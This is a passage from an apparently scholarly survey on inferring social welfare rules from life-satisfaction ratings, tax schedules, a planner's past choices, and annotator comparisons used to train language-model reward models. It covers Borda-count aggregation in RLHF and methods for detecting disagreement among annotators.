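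Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested how much this matters in practice. They reproduced 73 economics papers on well-being, with more than 28,000 estimates, and ran experiments on how people use rating scales. About 60 percent of the results could change sign if r could have any increasing shape, but only about 25 percent could if r was no more curved than the experiments made plausible. The relative sizes of effects were less reliable than their signs. For example, the estimated income needed to compensate for unemployment varied a great deal even when r was only mildly curved.

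The curvature of v is also a relative size, because it compares the effect of a dollar at one income with its effect at another. The stability of the signs therefore gives an observer little reassurance about it, but she can still ask how uneven the scale would have to be to fit a given curvature. Kaiser and Lepinteur give a scale a score of 0 if all its steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole range. In the table of incomes, linear welfare requires each point to be worth four times as much as the one below. If this pattern continued from 0 to 10, the score would be about 0.75. Square-root welfare requires each point to be worth twice as much as the one below, for a score of about 0.51. In the experiments, departures from equal steps were small and extreme ones were rare, which counts against both. Unevenness confined to the middle of the scale would score lower, but it would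 need a separate explanation.

These experiments are the best evidence that r is close to linear. But experimenters cannot measure welfare the way Oswald measured height, so they have to compare one kind of report with another or assume that people rate their lives as they rate other things. A respondent who treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 9 may be making the kind of mistake Greene and Baron described.

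Some methods rely less on r. Kaiser and Lepinteur mention a proposal by Liu and Netzer to use response times, because people tend to answer faster when they are further from the boundary between two answers. Response times give information about differences between people who choose the same answer, provided that speed depends on distance in a known way. An analyst could also compare medians, which keep their order under any increasing r that everyone shares. But a utilitarian needs averages, and a comparison of medians ignores how much anyone other than the person at the median gains or loses.

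*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) estimates personal and social utilities for life satisfaction ratings, and rejects the practice of adding up ratings as if every point were the same amount of welfare. If an observer compared the personal and social utilities, r would cancel out, because both functions apply to the same ratings. She would still have to assume that the personal utilities measure welfare. If those utilities were estimated from choices under risk, this assumption would be Bernoulli's hypothesis again.

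### When people use the scale differently

Suppose everyone's reporting function is a straight line, but the line differs from person to person, so that person i's rating is aᵢ + bᵢ × welfare. These differences don't matter for studying Ann alone. If her rating rises from 4 to 5 and then to 7, the second improvement is twice as large as the first, whatever her a and b are. Some conclusions about her hold even if r is curved. If losing her job would lower her rating from 7 to 6, and so would losing a third of her income, the two losses are equally bad for her.

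Comparisons between people depend more on how each person uses the scale. Suppose a policy would raise Ann's rating from 4 to 6 and lower Ben's from 7 to 6, and the society rejects it. Going by the ratings, the society seems to favour the better off, since it refuses to give Ann two points when Ben would lose only one. But if Ben avoids extreme answers and each of his points represents as much welfare as three of Ann's, the policy would reduce total welfare, and a utilitarian would reject it too. As with utility scales, adding up welfare requires comparable units, which depend on the bᵢ, and giving priority to the worse off also requires comparable levels, which depend on the aᵢ as well.

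Oswald's study of height shows how much such lines can differ. He asked people to rate their height compared with others of their own gender. According to the lines he fitted, a woman who is 172 centimetres tall would rate herself at about 6.8 out of 10, and a man of the same height at about 4.6. Neither is mistaken, because their comparison groups differ. Questions about life satisfaction usually name no comparison group, so respondents can choose their own.

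If differences in scale use are unrelated to income, they largely average out when an analyst estimates v from thousands of people. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the differences were mostly of this kind. Layard and colleagues also removed any constant difference between countries, in case Danes describe the same level of welfare more positively than Poles do. This keeps such a difference from biasing their estimate of ρ, but it discards the information a prioritarian would need to tell whether Danes really are better off. It also doesn't correct for standards that change with income. If standards rise mainly among the rich, ratings will level off too soon as income rises, v will look too concave, and the observer will underestimate the society's priority for the worse off.

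Bond and Lang tested for a common reporting function wherever they could, and rejected it every time. With three answers there is nothing to test, because the two boundaries set the zero and unit, and a mean and a variance then exactly fit the share of people giving each answer. A fourth answer adds a third boundary, which should be in the same place for every group if they share a reporting function. In European data it moved with age. This could mean that age groups use the scale differently, or that the test is wrong to assume happiness is normally distributed. The test would also miss a group whose boundaries were all shifted or stretched together, since that looks the same as a different mean and variance. Such shifts and stretches are the differences in a and b that matter most for adding up welfare.

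*What is the public's social welfare function?* defends comparability by pointing out that life satisfaction is correlated with people's circumstances and behaviour, which would be unlikely if everyone used the scale in a completely different way. Layard and colleagues add that people's ratings agree to some extent with their friends' ratings of them and with measures of brain activity. These findings give good reason to think that ratings contain information about welfare. But the correlations would still appear if half the population used only the middle of the scale, so they do not show that a point on the scale represents the same amount of welfare for different people.

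Even if r were a straight line and the same for everyone, the observer would not know which rating corresponds to zero welfare. Layard and colleagues doubt that "zero happiness" has a clear meaning. The observer could still tell a prioritarian society from a utilitarian one, because a concave g stays concave wherever the zero lies, but she could not measure γ. Suppose a society values an extra point twice as much for someone at 4 as for someone at 8. If welfare is zero at a rating of 0, the second person has twice the welfare of the first, and γ is 1. If welfare is zero at a rating of 2, the second person has three times the welfare of the first, and γ is about 0.63.

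## Inferring a decision-maker's rule when people's utilities are assumed

Some researchers assume, rather than measure, how each person's utility depends on what she gets. They then observe what a government or agency did and work out which rule would make those decisions the best available. Economists do this with tax schedules, and computer scientists have proposed doing it with records of past choices between policies.

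### From a tax schedule to welfare weights

Okun asked his readers how much money they would accept losing in a transfer from rich to poor. Economists who use the inverse-optimum method instead estimate the loss in a real tax system. They assume that the government has redistributed exactly as much as it wants to, given that loss, and then infer what values would lead it to choose that amount.

Suppose people with high incomes pay 50 percent on each extra euro. The government considers a slightly higher rate, which would take another €100 from them if they went on earning as much as before. In fact they will earn a little less, and the government will lose the tax on what they no longer earn. If it loses €50 this way, it has €50 more to spend and the high earners are €100 worse off. (Earning less hardly adds to their loss, because they valued the last euro they earned about as much as the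 effort it took.)

If a government considers 50 percent the best rate, it must see no gain in raising the rate to make this trade or in lowering it to make the reverse trade. It must therefore value a euro of high earners' income half as much as a euro of public money, which means the welfare weight on their income is 0.5.

Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, give a formula for this weight. If a change in income does not itself affect how much high earners work, it is

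weight = 1 − a × e × t/(1 − t).

Here t is the tax rate on an extra euro. The elasticity e is the percentage by which people's earnings rise when the share they keep of each extra euro rises by 1 percent. The parameter a describes the top of the income distribution and is larger when very high incomes are rarer. The table uses t = 50 percent and a = 2.

| Elasticity e | Revenue lost for each €100 the higher rate would otherwise collect | Welfare weight on high earners' income |
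|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | €20 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | €50 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | €100 | 0 |
| 0.6 | €120 | −0.2 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no other tax rate would bring in more revenue. At 0.6, a tax cut would increase revenue and make high earners better off. A government that knowingly kept the rate would then have to regard high earners' gains as bad in themselves, which neither a utilitarian nor a prioritarian does.

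Researchers can repeat the exercise at every income. A higher marginal tax rate at one income discourages work among people who earn about that much, but it collects more money from everyone who earns more. The weights therefore depend on how many people earn close to each income as well as on the tax rates.

### What the weights leave open

The weight on a euro for someone with income x is g′(v(x)) × v′(x), divided by the value of a euro of public money. The slope v′ is the welfare that the euro adds, and g′ is the value of one more unit of that person's welfare. Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling all the weights would justify the same taxes.

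Suppose an observer finds that the weights at incomes of 20,000 and 80,000 are in the ratio 4:1. All the pairs below fit.

| Welfare v(x) | Priority function g(w) | Extra welfare from a euro, poorer relative to richer | Value of a unit of welfare, poorer relative to richer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln x | None (welfare is summed) | 4 | 1 |
| √x | 2 ln w | 2 | 2 |
| x | ln w | 1 | 4 |

The first two pairs are Models A and B, and all three have the same composite function, ln x. Even with a complete set of weights, the observer learns only the slope of that function, which she could also learn from choices between income distributions.

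An observer with only one tax schedule cannot tell a prioritarian rule from a generalised Gini rule, which weights people by their rank, whereas someone who could offer a society any two income distributions could. The schedule is a single choice, made when each income corresponded to a particular rank. If welfare is proportional to income, a generalised Gini rule that gives four times as much weight to people at the lower of the two ranks produces the same 4:1 ratio as the prioritarian rule. To tell them apart, the observer would need a second schedule, from a time when an income of 20,000 had a different rank, and would have to assume that the government's values had not changed in between.

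The analyst also cannot learn v from how people respond to taxes. People choose the combination of income and effort that gives them the highest utility, and that combination stays the same if the analyst replaces their utility with its logarithm. Bourguignon and Spadaro (2008), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, base their main results on a utility function in which each extra euro of consumption adds the same amount for everyone. Any extra weight on the poor must then come from the function that turns utility into social welfare, so their finding that this function is concave is not evidence that the decision-maker gives priority to the worse off.

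### France, the Netherlands and the United States

Bourguignon and Spadaro applied the method to a 1995 French household survey. Among single workers, the tax rate on an extra franc, counting income taxes and benefits, rose from 18 percent for the lowest earners to 36 percent for the highest. The implied weights were positive everywhere and fell as wages rose, whether they assumed a labour-supply elasticity of 0.1 or 0.5.

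When they also counted health insurance contributions, which added about 15 percentage points to the rates, the weight on the richest 5 percent became negative at an elasticity of 0.5. By trial and error, they found that the weight turned negative once the elasticity passed about 0.35, compared with 0.75 without the contributions. They concluded that the French authorities either believed that people respond little to taxes or were willing to hurt the rich for no one's benefit. In 1984 Ahmad and Stern had found that India's indirect taxes implied negative weights for some people, and had used those weights to design reforms that would make everyone better off.

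A government can only allow for the losses from redistribution that it expects, so an analyst with a perfect estimate of the elasticity would still misread the rule of a government that had a different figure in mind. *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences in Europe and the US* (2014) compares 18 countries using elasticities estimated from the same data as the incomes. This makes the estimated losses more accurate but doesn't show what losses each government expected.

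Jacobs and colleagues found a case where this problem is less serious. Before Dutch elections, the main parties send their tax and benefit plans to the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, which publishes the expected effects. The parties therefore know which elasticities the bureau uses. Jacobs and colleagues used the same elasticities to work out the weights implied by four parties' plans for the 2002 election.

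All four parties gave more weight to the poor than to the rich, and the left-wing parties did so more strongly. But the weights rose from the working poor to about the 25th percentile of earnings and stayed high until about the median. They then fell to close to zero or slightly negative at the top. When Jacobs and colleagues halved the elasticities, the negative weights disappeared but the rise towards the middle remained.

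That rise is hard to reconcile with either utilitarianism or prioritarianism. Under both, an extra euro would be worth more if it went to the working poor than to people on middle incomes, unless it added more to the welfare of people on middle incomes. Jacobs and colleagues consider whether people on middle incomes might face higher costs of working, for example because they have children. They think this is unlikely to explain the rise, because the pattern also appeared within each type of household, including single people without children.

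*Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) estimates weights for the United States from all 2012 income tax returns. The weights fall from about 1.15 for the lowest incomes to 0.65 for the highest, a ratio of 1.77. They fall more steeply if people respond more to taxes, but in the main estimates no two weights differ by more than a factor of two.

A ratio of 1.77 is small for such a wide range of incomes. Suppose it applied to incomes of 20,000 and 400,000, and welfare were logarithmic in income. A dollar would then add 20 times as much welfare to the poorer person, so the government would be giving each unit of that person's welfare about an eleventh of the weight it gave the richer person's. A utilitarian government would choose the same ratio only if ρ were about 0.19. Layard and colleagues estimated ρ at 1.26 from life satisfaction. Someone who trusts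 their estimate must conclude that American tax policy either favours the better off or does not express a rule of this kind.

### Power, habit and error

Hendren does not need to take a position on this, because he uses the weights as prices. Giving low earners another dollar costs the government $1.15, since some of them change how much they work to qualify for more support. Giving high earners another dollar costs $0.65, since they then earn more and pay tax on it.

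Suppose a project would give low earners a dollar and cost high earners $1.50. Taking $1.50 from high earners through taxes would raise only about $0.98, which is not enough to give low earners a dollar, so the project helps low earners at a lower cost to high earners than taxes could. If the project cost high earners $2, the government could instead take the $2 in taxes, give low earners their dollar and have 15 cents left over. These comparisons would be valid even if Congress had set the tax rates at random.

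The weights are evidence of the government's values only if it chose the schedule because it thought no other was better. The method does little to test that assumption, since nearly any schedule implies some set of weights. For instance, a country with no taxes or benefits gets a weight of 1 at every income. Its government might value everyone's income equally, or it might be unable to collect taxes. Smoothly falling weights do not show that the government was maximising anything, though weights that rise with income or turn negative are a sign that something is wrong.

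Jacobs and colleagues heed the warning by calling their numbers "political weights" rather than social welfare weights. A party that needs votes has reason to favour people with middle incomes, because many voters are in that group. Dutch parties must also form coalitions after an election, which discourages them from proposing plans far from the existing system. Three of the four plans changed the variation in the weights by only 2 to 5 percent, and the Socialist Party's changed it the most, by 14 percent, although the parties disagreed sharply in the campaign. Bourguignon and Spadaro later wrote that tax schedules may owe more to political forces than to a well-defined social objective.

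Some features of the weights look accidental. The Socialist Party proposed to withdraw a child subsidy at an income of €90,000, which made the weights jump and fall suddenly around that income. The party probably chose €90,000 because it is a round number, not because it cared much more about families just below that income than about those just above it.

Comparing parties may be safer than interpreting any one party's weights. All four faced the same income distribution and the same official elasticities, so errors in either would affect their weights in similar ways. The left-wing parties gave more weight to the poor, which is some evidence about values. But parties also differ in which voters they hope to win, and comparing their weights does not correct for that.

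A government may also have aims unrelated to how well off people are. If it thinks work is good in itself, it may tax low earners lightly to encourage them to work, and the method will then understate its concern for them. If it wants to curb rent-seeking by executives, it may tax top incomes heavily without caring less about the people who earn them.

*Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (2021) argues that weights that depend directly on such considerations can lead to inconsistent comparisons between tax policies. A libertarian government, for example, might give more weight to people the more tax they have already paid. If its comparisons are inconsistent, an observer could measure the government's weights correctly at the current tax schedule and still find no social welfare function behind them.

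Researchers can calculate welfare weights even when nobody weighed anyone's interests. For algorithms that classify people, *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) finds the weights under which an algorithm's decisions would maximise a weighted sum of utilities, and proposes comparing them across groups to see whom the decisions favour. This is a useful check on the results, but if the algorithm was trained to minimise errors, the weights don't reflect a judgement about whose utility matters more. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* describes a similar exercise by Backus and co-authors, who start from a planner that maximises consumer surplus, measured in dollars. The implied weights on individual welfare are higher for people with high incomes.

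### Learning a rule from past decisions

Pardeshi and colleagues assume more about utility and less about the decision-maker's skill. For each option, their observer knows a positive utility for each of d people. She sees either the planner's score for the option or which of two options the planner preferred, and the planner may make mistakes. She assumes that the planner ranks options by a weighted power mean,

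M = (w₁u₁^p + w₂u₂^p + … + w_d u_d^p)^(1/p),

where uᵢ is person i's utility and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. With equal weights, p = 1, 0 and −∞ again give the utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules. The family also includes rules with p above 1, which favour the better off.

Pardeshi and colleagues ask how many comparisons the observer needs before she can predict new ones reliably. This depends on how flexible the family of rules is, which they measure by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of comparisons for which every possible set of answers fits some rule in the family. If the observer knows the weights, only p is unknown, and the VC dimension is below 2(log₂ d + 1). If she must learn the weights too, it is at most 8(d log₂ d + 1). The number of comparisons she needs therefore grows at most in proportion to log d in the first case and d log d in the second.

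| Number of people | Upper limit on VC dimension, weights known | Upper limit on VC dimension, weights unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10 | 608 |
| 100 million | 55 | About 21 billion |

If a planner weighted everyone equally, an observer could learn how averse the planner is to inequality from few comparisons, even for a whole country. Learning a separate weight for each citizen would be infeasible, but the observer could group people and learn one weight per group.

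These bounds apply to predicting the planner's choices and don't guarantee that the observer can identify p. If the planner's past choices mostly involved options that every plausible p ranks the same way, the observer will predict similar choices well and still not know p. To identify p, she would need choices like the earlier one between (3, 1) and (2, 2), where a small change in p changes which option ranks higher.

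Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method with data from an American nonprofit whose volunteers deliver donated food. Lee and co-authors had previously worked with 18 donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to estimate how each would value sending a donation to any of several hundred organisations. The estimates used eight features, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the organisation's last donation.

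Pardeshi and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated planner. They chose p, drew the 18 weights at random, generated decisions with errors, and checked whether the algorithm could recover p and the weights. When the data were scores and p was 2.72, the estimates of both improved with more data and smaller errors. When the data were comparisons and p was −1.62, the estimates of the weights again improved, but the estimates of p varied more. They were more consistent when p was 1.62, perhaps because a change in p affects the fit less when p is negative. The study therefore shows that the method can recover a rule when the utilities are right, but it does not report which rule the nonprofit follows.

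### When the recorded utilities have the wrong curvature

Suppose the observer's record contains not each person's true utility u but u^a, with the same positive a for everyone. If the planner uses a power mean with exponent p, the observer can reproduce all the planner's choices with exponent p/a:

(w₁(u₁^a)^(p/a) + … + w_d(u_d^a)^(p/a))^(a/p) = (w₁u₁^p + … + w_d u_d^p)^(a/p) = M^a.

M^a rises whenever M does, so it ranks the options the same way, and the weights do not change. An observer with unlimited data will infer p/a and find that it fits perfectly.

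The table shows a utilitarian planner choosing between two options for two people. The planner picks the first option because its total utility is 26, compared with 25 for the second.

| What the observer records | First option | Second option | Exponent that fits | Sum of recorded utilities raised to that exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utility | (25, 1) | (16, 9) | 1 | 26 and 25 |
| Its square (a = 2) | (625, 1) | (256, 81) | 0.5 | 26 and 25 |
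| Its square root (a = ½) | (5, 1) | (4, 3) | 2 | 26 and 25 |

The same utilitarian looks like a prioritarian in the second row and like someone who favours the better off in the third. This is another form of the ambiguity between ρ and γ. If welfare is income to the power 1 − ρ and p is 1 − γ, the choices identify only the product (1 − ρ)p, so an analyst who assumes an exponent on income twice as large will estimate a p half as large.

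The planner's mistakes do not help the observer. In Pardeshi and colleagues' more realistic model of error, the planner chooses option u over option v with probability

1/(1 + e^(−τ(ln M(u) − ln M(v)))),

where a larger τ means fewer mistakes. If τ is 1 and one option's power mean is twice the other's, the planner picks the better option two thirds of the time. Recording utilities as their a-th powers multiplies the difference in logarithms by a, so an observer who estimates τ from the data will find τ/a in its place. The predicted frequency of every mistake is then the same as before.

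An error of this kind cannot change the sign of p. A Nash planner's p is still 0, and a negative p, which implies that the planner is a prioritarian, stays negative. This holds only for errors that take the form of a power. If the observer recorded e^u instead of u, multiplying the recorded utilities would amount to adding the true ones, so a utilitarian would appear to follow the Nash rule.

Errors that differ between people can distort the inferred weights. Suppose the observer mistakenly doubles all of Ben's utilities. The earlier examples with Ann and Ben imply that she will halve his weight if the planner uses a weighted sum and leave it unchanged if p is 0. If p is −1, she will double it. If she instead knew that everyone had equal weight, she might find no exponent that fit, and with enough data she would see that something was wrong. The same is true if the value of a differs from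 person to person. With limited data, though, she might mistake the poor fit for carelessness by the planner.

The food-donation study illustrates how a wrong value of a could arise. Lee and co-authors inferred people's utilities from their choices between pairs of recipients. Those choices give only the order of a volunteer's preferences, so the size of the gaps between options depends on the statistical model that turns choices into numbers. Pardeshi and colleagues accept that such estimates are not fully accurate and leave estimated utilities to future work. More data about the volunteers could reduce random errors in the estimates, but would not correct a shared value of a that came from the model.

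An observer who is unsure of a can still report a range for p. If she estimates an exponent of 0.4 and is confident that a lies between ½ and 2, the true p lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the planner is not a utilitarian. If she estimates 0.6, the range runs from 0.3 to 1.2, which includes 1, so she cannot tell whether the planner is a utilitarian. When the estimate is positive, the planner is a utilitarian exactly when a equals 1 divided by the estimate, so she can also consider whether an error of that size is plausible.

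Pardeshi and colleagues hope that people will use learned rules to understand past decisions and to imitate a successful decision-maker in other domains. A wrong value of a does no harm to imitation if the new utilities contain the same error. But if an agency learned p = 0.5 from squared utilities and then applied it to a problem where it had measured utilities correctly, it would choose (16, 9) over (25, 1), since the square roots sum to 7 and 6, respectively. The utilitarian planner it meant to imitate would have chosen (25, 1).

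## What comparisons from many annotators can and cannot identify

The observer in Pardeshi and colleagues' work knew everyone's utilities and had to learn the planner's rule. Developers of language models usually have the opposite problem, because they can choose the rule but have to learn what people value from quick comparisons between answers.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt with two possible answers and pick the one they prefer. The developers then fit a reward model, which gives every answer y a score r(y), using the Bradley–Terry formula:

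probability of preferring y to z = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. The developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The datasets typically don't record who made each choice, and the formula treats disagreement as random error around one shared utility function. If annotators want different things, fitting a single score per answer combines their preferences by some rule, even if nobody chose it.

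### The rule built into the fit

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that the rule is a version of the Borda count, a voting method from the 18th century. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to another answer picked at random. The result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof:

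1. At the best fit, no small change in r(y) improves the fit. With the Bradley–Terry formula, this means that y's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score.
2. The average predicted win rate is f(r(y)), where f(r) is the average of 1/(1 + e^(−(r − r(z)))) over all answers z, counting an answer's comparison with itself as a tie. The function f is the same for every answer and always rises with r.
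3. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher r.

Suppose 60 percent of annotators have utilities of 10, 1 and 0 for answers A, B and C, while the other 40 percent have utilities of 0, 2 and 1. Everyone always chooses the answer they like better.

| Answer | Win rates | Borda score | Fitted score, with A at 0 | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.60 | 0 | 6.0 |
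| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 0.70 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 0.20 | −1.24 | 0.4 |

The reward model ranks B first and predicts that 58 percent of annotators prefer it to A, although only 40 percent do. The model ranks the wrong answer first even though the majority in every pair prefers the answer with the higher mean utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

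When annotators choose without error, the fit adds up their rankings. Each annotator's contribution to an answer's Borda score is the share of answers she ranks below it. The majority's large gap between A and B and the minority's small gap between B and C each count as one place in the ranking. The fit therefore does compare people, using one place in the ranking as the common unit.

This unit depends on which answers the developers include. Without C, the fit would rank A above B. A would also come first if they included C and four nearly identical versions of A, and annotators split evenly between those versions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide which answers count as close.

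Real training departs from the ideal case in ways that change the rule. Some developers replace the annotators' split on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win and would put A first. Real reward models also use shared parameters to score all answers, so they can't always give each answer the score that fits it best. As a result, they can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, also follows the Borda count.

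### Why win rates do not determine total welfare

A developer who wanted to maximise total utility would need to know the mean utility gap between answers. Suppose the Bradley–Terry formula describes each annotator's choices, but annotators have different utilities. An annotator who chooses the first of two answers with probability p then has a utility gap of ln(p/(1 − p)) in favour of that answer. In each population below, the first answer wins 50 percent of comparisons.

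| Population | Probability of choosing the first answer | Mean utility gap |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 0.5 | 0 |
| One third like the first answer a lot | 0.9 for one third, 0.3 for two thirds | +0.17 |
| One third dislike it a lot | 0.1 for one third, 0.7 for two thirds | −0.17 |

In the second row, the gaps are 2.20 for one third of the annotators and −0.85 for the rest, so the mean is positive. A utilitarian should choose the first answer in that row, the second answer in the last row, and either answer in the first row. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of 50 percent more precise.

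The same problem arises for any response function F that turns a utility gap into a probability, unless F is a straight line. The win rate is the average of F over the population, so if F bends, two populations can have the same win rate and different average gaps. If F were a straight line, the win rate would determine the average gap, but a straight line cannot keep rising once it reaches 100 percent. When annotators choose without error, the win rate shows only what share of people prefer each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by mean utility, even from unlimited data of this kind.

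The resulting mistakes can be large. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) consider a population in which 70 percent have a utility gap of 1 in favour of an option and 30 percent have a gap of M against it. The mean gap is −2.3 when M = 10 and −29.3 when M = 100, but the option wins 51.2 percent of comparisons in both cases, so standard RLHF picks it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-application chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This benefits the majority slightly but does much more harm to the students who needed the information. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous, since a small group with very strong demands could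 then decide the outcome.

Aouad and colleagues show that when utility is linear in an answer's features and the differences between answers are normally distributed, the fit points in the direction of a weighted average of annotators' utilities. Each annotator's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the comparisons, where p is her probability of choosing the first answer, so the weight is lower the more consistently she chooses. As her preferences get stronger, her weight falls roughly in inverse proportion, so her influence levels off instead of vanishing, and a very strong preference counts much like a vote. The paper's conclusion that the fit ignores the people who care most therefore overstates the effect.

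Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit ranks answers by mean utility when people's deviations from the mean are independent across answers and equally spread out for each one. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet the equal-spread condition, because people disagree far more about the value of the grant information than about the alternatives.

### Utility measured in units of error

The gaps of 2.20 and −0.85 in the table are based on the assumption that everyone makes random errors of the same size. The Bradley–Terry formula gives only the size of a person's utility gap relative to her errors. If Ben's gaps are twice as large as Ann's and his errors are also twice as large, they choose the same answers equally often.

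Suppose that in the second row, the two thirds who lean against the first answer make errors twice as large as the other third's, perhaps because they read quickly. Their true gap is then −1.69, and the mean gap is about −0.40 instead of +0.17. The sign changes once their errors are about 30 percent larger than the other third's. An observer who knew every annotator's exact choice probabilities would therefore still need a common error scale to say which answer has the higher total.

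This is similar to Edgeworth's proposal to count just-noticeable differences, and it has the same weakness. Someone may choose consistently because she cares a lot, or because she is careful or knows the subject well. Aouad and colleagues justify maximising mean utility by citing Harsanyi's theorem, but that theorem concerns vNM utilities, which need not match how consistently a person picks one answer over another.

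### Traces of disagreement in anonymous data

Developers can sometimes detect disagreement among annotators even when they cannot measure welfare. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a range of possible utilities for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on a public dataset in which some annotators had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89 percent of the variation in fitted utility for the helpfulness data, 77 percent for the harmlessness data, and 53 percent for the two combined. The lower combined figure revealed the conflict, even though the method used no record of which instructions each annotator had followed.

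They then ranked answers by the low end of each range, which penalises answers that people disagree about. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, the standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 percent of the time, and the best cautious version did so 13 percent of the time. The cautious version was 66 percent accurate in judging helpfulness, compared with 68 percent for the standard model.

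This is a practical gain, but the method assumes that an annotator's utility for one answer is unrelated to her utility for the other. If a population split evenly on every pair, the method could not distinguish disagreement from indifference.

### Two comparisons per annotator

That case matters for egalitarian rules. Suppose answers to a political question can lean left or right and can be long or short. In one population, half the annotators want a left-leaning answer, half want a right-leaning one, and nobody cares much about length. In the other, half want a long answer, half want a short one, and nobody cares much about politics.

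| | People disagree about politics | People disagree about length |
|---|---|---|
| Left and long, against right and short | 50% each | 50% each |
| Left and short, against right and long | 50% each | 50% each |
| One person's answers to both questions | Same political lean | Opposite political leans |

If each annotator answers only one question, the two populations look identical, so an egalitarian trying to avoid an answer that half the people hate would not know whether to avoid a political slant or an extreme length. The last row distinguishes the populations when each annotator answers both questions.

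Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) generalise this example in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. In their model, an annotator's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and her list of weights is her type. They assume that developers can find pairs of answers that differ in any direction in the space of features. They also assume that annotators always choose the answer they like better, though the results for two or more comparisons extend to noisy choices.

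Under these assumptions, one comparison per annotator identifies the average type, and so the answer with the highest total utility. Each annotator favours the half of all possible directions centred on her own type, so the average of those directions points along her type. Adding these averages across annotators gives the average type.

This seems to contradict the earlier result about win rates only because Ge and colleagues give every type a length of one, so everyone has the same overall strength of preference. In the 70/30 example, their method would favour the option whatever the value of M. Like relative utilitarianism, this convention treats people as equal by assumption.

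One comparison per annotator does not identify the spread of types. Adding equal numbers of people with exactly opposite tastes adds the same number of votes to both sides of every comparison, so these people are hard to detect. Two comparisons per annotator show how the same person's answers are correlated, and Ge and colleagues prove that this identifies the full distribution of types. They suggest using that distribution to maximise mean utility minus a penalty for the standard deviation of utility across people.

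Such a rule needs more than the distribution of types, because it also depends on who is better off to begin with. Comparisons don't show this, since they reveal only differences in utility between answers. In the first population, a neutral answer seems more equal than a left-leaning one. But if the people who want left-leaning answers are much worse off, the left-leaning answer might narrow the gap. Ge and colleagues' model rules this out by giving everyone zero utility at the same point in the space of features.

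They also show that a single graded comparison can replace the two ordinary ones. The annotator says whether she strongly prefers the first answer, meaning her utility gap exceeds some threshold. For almost any threshold, this identifies the whole distribution if developers can also control how far apart the answers are. The result also requires "strongly" to mean the same thing to everyone, which is much like assuming that everyone has the same just-noticeable difference.

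According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis reach a similar conclusion for annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry formula. With a linear model and some further conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the distribution of types, but one is not. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes their work as a case for ternary or other richer feedback. In their model, annotators' utilities can differ in strength, but these strengths are comparable because the formula assumes the same error scale for everyone.

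These results depend heavily on the linear structure. Suppose developers could ask each annotator about the same pair twice and get independent answers. If everyone were indifferent, the two answers would agree 50 percent of the time. If half the annotators chose the first option with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, the answers would agree 82 percent of the time, so the developers could detect the split. But the answers would agree 66 percent of the time in both of the earlier populations, with mean gaps of +0.17 and −0.17. Telling those populations apart requires a third answer from each annotator, or assumptions that link this pair of options to others.

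An even split may also occur without lasting differences between people. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether disagreement in such data reflects lasting differences, responses that a forced choice hides, or both. An annotator who thinks two answers are equally good, or can't compare them, still has to pick one. Letting annotators say so would separate some of the indifferent ones from those with opposing preferences.

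### Choosing the best of three

Developers could instead show each annotator three answers and ask for the best. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) treats an annotator's utilities for all the answers as a random draw from a joint normal distribution. The goal is to learn the distribution's means and covariances. The covariances show whether people who like one answer also tend to like another.

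Pairwise choices cannot identify the covariances. The win rate of A over B depends only on the mean gap divided by the standard deviation of the gap, so infinitely many combinations of means and covariances fit the same win rates. If all the means are equal, every win rate is 50 percent whatever the covariances are. The table shows how three-way choices help in that case.

| Utilities for A, B and C | Every pairwise win rate | Choose A | Choose B | Choose C |
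|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and equally spread out | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Almost the same for A and B, independent for C | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

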